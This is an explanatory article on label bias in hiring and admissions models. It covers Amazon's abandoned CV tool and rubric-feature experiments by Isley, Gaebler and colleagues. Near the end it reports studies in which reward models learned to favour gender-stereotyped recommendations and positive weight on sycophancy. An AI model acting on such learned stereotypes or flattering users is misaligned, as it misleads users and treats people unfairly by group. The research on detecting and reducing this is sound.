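A stereotype association that survives training would also contribute to the baseline gap, so a firm that finds such a gap needs to know whether it comes from the association or from missing facts about qualifications. The firm can add better measures of those qualifications and repeat the test. If the gap shrinks, missing facts were probably responsible. A gap that persists is weaker evidence of a stereotype association, because the firm may not have added the right facts. Label bias can still widen the gap even when the model has better measures. When Isley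 and colleagues gave their model both the embeddings and the officers' criteria, the gap was close to zero with true labels but grew as they injected more bias into the labels.

### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014, Amazon began building a CV-screening tool that gave applicants one to five stars, according to Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the program neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said it could still discriminate in other ways. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three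 years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* gives the usual explanation that a program looking for CVs like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Isley and colleagues also blamed biased past decisions in the first version of their paper, in May 2026, but they added missing facts as a rival explanation in the revised version.

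Suppose Amazon's past decisions had been fair, and male applicants had, on average, more experience with a programming language the job required. If the tool detected the word "women's" but measured that experience badly, the word would predict rejection. The tool would then penalise a woman with plenty of experience because female applicants had less on average.

This is more plausible because, according to Dastin's report, Amazon shut the project down when the tool was returning results almost at random. That suggests the tool had captured little about who was qualified, and group signals are most useful as a substitute when better information is missing. However, unfair or inconsistent labels could also have made the results poor, and the public reports do not give enough information to tell. Amazon's engineers could have investigated by adding better measures of skill and by having new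 assessors review a sample of rejected women.

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect neutralising a few terms to be enough. If other words on a CV still reveal gender, a model can use them to reproduce unfair decisions or fill in missing facts.

### Making embeddings uncorrelated with gender

Isley and colleagues first tried a method related to projection, adjusting the embeddings so that every number in them was uncorrelated with gender. If such a method removed all information about gender, women's share of the admitted class would equal their share of the applicants, even if the women were better qualified on average. The researchers say this might be illegal gender balancing in the United States.

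In the experiment, the class admitted with this remedy was weaker than the one admitted with the rubric features, and a moderate counterfactual gap remained. The gap may remain because the adjustment removes the whole average difference between real men and women, including differences in experience, while a counterfactual swap changes only names, pronouns and similar signals. The adjustment can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of the swap.

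### Redacting gender signals

Redaction removes group signals before the text reaches the embedding model. It changes "he" and "she" to "they" and replaces the name with a placeholder. The counterfactual gap is then exactly zero, because the male and female versions of an application become identical.

A model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%. On average, the words that applicants and their referees choose and the activities they describe differ enough by the applicant's gender to reveal it much of the time. A model trained on biased labels can therefore still learn the penalty.

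Suppose two redacted applications are equally good. One describes work that is more common among women, and its embedding implies a 30% chance that the applicant is a man. The other implies a 70% chance. At *b* = 1, label bias changes the first score by 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 points and the second by +0.4, a difference of 0.8. Swapping the name on either application before redaction changes neither score, so a counterfactual test does not detect the bias. A man who submitted the first application would also lose 0.4 points, but most of the people who lose points are women.

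The counterfactual test passes because it checks only the signals that the redaction removed. To find the remaining bias, a firm needs trusted labels for real applications from both groups.

### Averaging over both versions

Another remedy is to keep the model unchanged and score each application twice, once in a male version and once in a female version. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores. Both versions of an application get the same average, so the counterfactual gap is again zero.

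In this study, averaging removes more of the label bias than redaction does, probably because it keeps π within a narrow range. When the swap moves π by 0.91, the average amount, π must be between 0 and 0.09 for the female version of the application and between 0.91 and 1 for the male version. With equal weights, the averaged π is between about 0.455 and 0.545, whatever else the application contains. Under the formula, label bias can then change the score by at most 0.09 × *b*.

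But averaging also removes the baseline gap, which was useful. In the public service example, the model gave women 1.0 point and men 0.4, and both figures were right on average. Averaging gives everyone 0.7, so it underrates women by 0.3 points and overrates men by the same amount. Isley and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Averaging generally did better than the other ways of altering or redacting the embeddings, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than rubric features did.

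### Scoring applications on relevant criteria

With rubric features, the developer includes only what experts consider relevant, rather than starting with the full text and trying to remove gender from it. Isley and colleagues began with the officers' scoring guide. They also watched the officers work, sat in on committee discussions and looked for missing criteria wherever a preliminary model disagreed sharply with an officer.

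This produced 396 features. Of these, 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in particular subjects), 39 from letters of recommendation (such as the strength of the endorsement), 14 from essays and eight from CVs. A language model, GPT-5 mini, read each document and filled in the values. A regression then learned each feature's weight from the same biased labels as before.

The table compares the results. The last two columns describe the class that the programme would admit if it took the top 20%.

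| Method | AUC for predicting gender | Counterfactual gap | Women admitted | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99.6% | Grows by about 1.8 points for each point of *b* | Almost none at *b* = 2.5 | Falls as *b* grows |
| Embeddings uncorrelated with gender | – | Moderate | Less balanced than with rubric features | Lower than with rubric features |
| Redacted text | 81.3% | Zero by design | Less balanced than with rubric features | Lower than with rubric features |
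| Average of both versions | – | Zero by design | Substantially fewer than with rubric features | Lower than with rubric features |
| Rubric features | 61.7% | Close to zero | Most balanced class | Highest |

Rubric features gave the most balanced and highest-scoring class at every level of injected bias. They were competitive but not always best when quality was measured by earlier grades or by scores on the GRE, a standardised admissions test. Isley and colleagues found similar patterns with other types of regression and embeddings. When they biased the labels towards white applicants instead of men, rubric features again kept the make-up of the class much more stable than embeddings did.

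The near-zero counterfactual gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap could not change the 335 features from transcripts. For the other documents, the researchers had the language model score both versions again. Most differences were close to zero, but some features shifted with the applicant's gender. The researchers did not check the scoring with a second language model, which might have different stereotype associations.

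This matters more in hiring, where an employer often has only a CV, because just eight of the 396 features came from CVs. A rubric for engineers would probably depend more on a language model's judgement, for example of how demanding a past project was. The engineering firm should therefore run counterfactual pairs through the scoring step itself, because a stereotype could enter there even if the criteria are fair.

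Writing the rubric also takes a lot of expert time. To test whether a shorter one would be enough, Isley and colleagues trained models on random subsets of their features. The counterfactual gap stayed near zero even with a tenth of the features, so a short rubric can prevent a direct penalty on women. But the quality of the admitted class rose as they added features, so a short rubric can still lead to worse admissions decisions.

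### When leaving information out improves predictions

Isley and colleagues tested a model that used both the rubric features and the embeddings, as a developer might do in the expectation that more information would improve predictions. It predicted the biased labels more accurately than a model using the rubric features alone, but predicted the true scores less accurately.

An earlier paper, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), explains the result. It examines when including a feature worsens a model's predictions of the true outcome if the model is trained on a biased substitute for that outcome. Its criterion is that the developer should leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on all the other features, the feature is positively correlated with the recorded label and negatively correlated with the true outcome,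 or the reverse.

Their main example is the court software that learns from arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on who offends. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one area and a tenth in another. Residents of both areas commit 10 offences a year on average, and people who commit unusually many or few in one year tend to move halfway back to that average the next. The table shows two people with the same arrest record.

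| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 7 | 15 |
| Expected arrests next year | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A model given the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. But a judge who reads the prediction as a risk of crime will consider that person more dangerous, even though the second is likely to commit twice as many offences. A model given only the arrest records rates the two people equally, which is still wrong but does not reverse their order.

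Whether to include neighbourhood depends on how it relates to behaviour. In the paper's simulations, leaving it out helped when it had little effect on offending, and including it helped when the effect was strong enough. The same pattern appeared in a test that combined the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county with simulated future offences. Nobody observes all real offences, so the records alone could not show which case applied.

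They also tested a case with a measure of the true outcome, using a synthetic copy of data from the American health algorithm that had predicted costs instead of medical need. One model predicted future costs from 150 features, and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the care programme had.

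Opposite signs are enough for a feature to do harm, but they aren't necessary. The proof in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues implies that in a linear model, a feature does harm whenever training on biased labels gives it more than twice its correct weight. If the correct weight is 3 and training gives the feature a weight of 7, including it produces an error of 4, while leaving it out produces an error of 3. A feature whose correct weight is zero does harm whenever the model uses it. If label errors are random and unrelated to any feature, however, extra information generally helps.

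The engineering firm can use its own file to calculate how a feature relates to its managers' decisions, but it needs a relabelled sample or an explicit assumption to learn how the feature relates to true ability. For example, the file may show that captaining a women's team lowers an applicant's chance of an interview, while new assessors find that captains are slightly better engineers than people with otherwise similar applications. The feature then relates to the decisions and to ability in opposite directions, so a model trained on the old decisions should not use it.

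Using rubric features applies this reasoning to the whole application at once. If the rubric contains everything that bears on an applicant's quality, the rest of the embedding can't improve a prediction of the true score and can only help the model predict errors in the labels.

The admissions data fit this account, but the test favoured the rubric. The "true" scores came from officers who used the same scoring guide that the researchers had used to build the rubric, so the rubric necessarily contained most of what determined those scores. As a check, Isley and colleagues used first-year grades in core quantitative courses for students who entered in 2024, and they raised men's grades and lowered women's in the training data. Compared with the embeddings, the rubric features again selected students with higher real grades and changed the gender balance much less. This is better evidence,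 although grades exist only for applicants who were admitted and enrolled.

### Label bias inside a good rubric

A rubric restricts which facts a model can use, but the model still learns their weights from the biased labels. If women do more public service and past officers underrated women, the model may learn too low a weight for public service. Qualified women would then lose points through a criterion that everyone accepts as relevant.

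Isley and colleagues tested this by changing which applicants they favoured. They raised the labels of people who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The model with rubric features still had a counterfactual gap near zero and admitted more women than the model with embeddings. But as the bias grew, the average true score of the applicants it admitted fell, eventually below that of the applicants admitted by the model with embeddings. The rubric listed the three subjects, so the model could reward them directly. The researchers had also exempted these subjects from the rule that keeps weights small, which made this a demanding test.

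For the engineering firm, career breaks are the obvious danger. If the rubric includes them, the model can learn the managers' old 10-point penalty from the file. Leaving them out prevents this, and loses no useful information if breaks have no bearing on the work. Criteria that matter but have the wrong weight, such as years of continuous experience, are harder to correct. They require better labels, or experts who set the weights themselves.

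Leaving out group membership can also be a mistake. Isley and colleagues note that some medical risks differ between groups, and that some institutions want to consider group membership to address past injustice. A rubric that excludes everything about groups prevents people from accounting for those risks or addressing past injustice in this way.

All these results come from one programme and from bias the researchers designed. Real assessors may be unfair in ways that vary with the application, so the rubric's advantage could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

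### Biased preferences between a model's answers

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied rubric features to reward models, which learn from preference data to score a chat model's answers. Reward models are usually neural networks, but theirs scores each answer on explicit criteria and adds up the weighted results. They drew 329 criteria from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and used 89 of them in the experiments.

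In the test of gender bias, a language model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women held at least 90% of the posts in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The language models themselves had produced the original preferences by choosing the better answer according to Anthropic's document, and 52% to 58% of those choices fitted the stereotype. The researchers then reversed each unstereotypical preference with a probability between 0 and 1, so that at 1 every preference fitted the stereotype.

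The researchers trained five neural reward models and a rubric-based one on these labels. Each reward model then picked the better answer for 1,000 new descriptions under both names, and they trained language models on the chosen answers. Finally, the language models made their own recommendations for about 200 further descriptions.

The share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially as the labels became more biased when the reward model was neural, but changed little when it was rubric-based. The results were similar for all three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Although the biased labels concerned only jobs, language models trained with the neural reward models also became more likely to recommend films that women had rated higher than men had to people with women's names, and films that men had rated higher to people with men's names.

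The rubric was resistant to the bias because it could not represent it. One criterion measures how far an answer changes when the person's group is hidden, but not whom the change benefits. Suppose the model would recommend becoming an electrician if it did not know the person's gender. The stereotyped answer for a man matches that recommendation and the one for a woman differs from it, so no single weight on the criterion can reward both. Bias could still enter through another criterion that correlates with stereotyped answers.

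The comparison was not entirely even. The neural models trained on 400 pairs of answers, all subject to the reversals. The rubric-based model trained on 200 of those pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects, which may have made its weights more stable. The researchers trained only one language model for each combination of settings, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

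Another advantage of explicit weights is that developers can read them. For Gemma, the weight on sycophancy (changing a judgement to suit the user) was positive, although Anthropic's document discourages sycophancy. After the researchers added a penalty, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The researchers also tried forbidding negative weights on desirable behaviour and positive weights on undesirable behaviour. In hiring, a similar rule could stop a model from treating public service as a fault, but not from giving it too little credit.

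The three papers behind this case for restricting a model's inputs share authors. Goel worked on all three, and Gaebler and Isley worked on the two that test rubric features against label bias. An experiment on human graders, described by ASCD, an association for educators, provides some separate support for explicit criteria. Teachers assessed one of two versions of a second-grade pupil's story, which differed only in whether a brother was called Dashawn or Connor. When they judged only whether the writing was below, at or above grade level, they were 4.7 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version at grade level. When they used a scoring rubric, the difference nearly disappeared. A rubric may therefore also reduce bias in the labels used to train a model.
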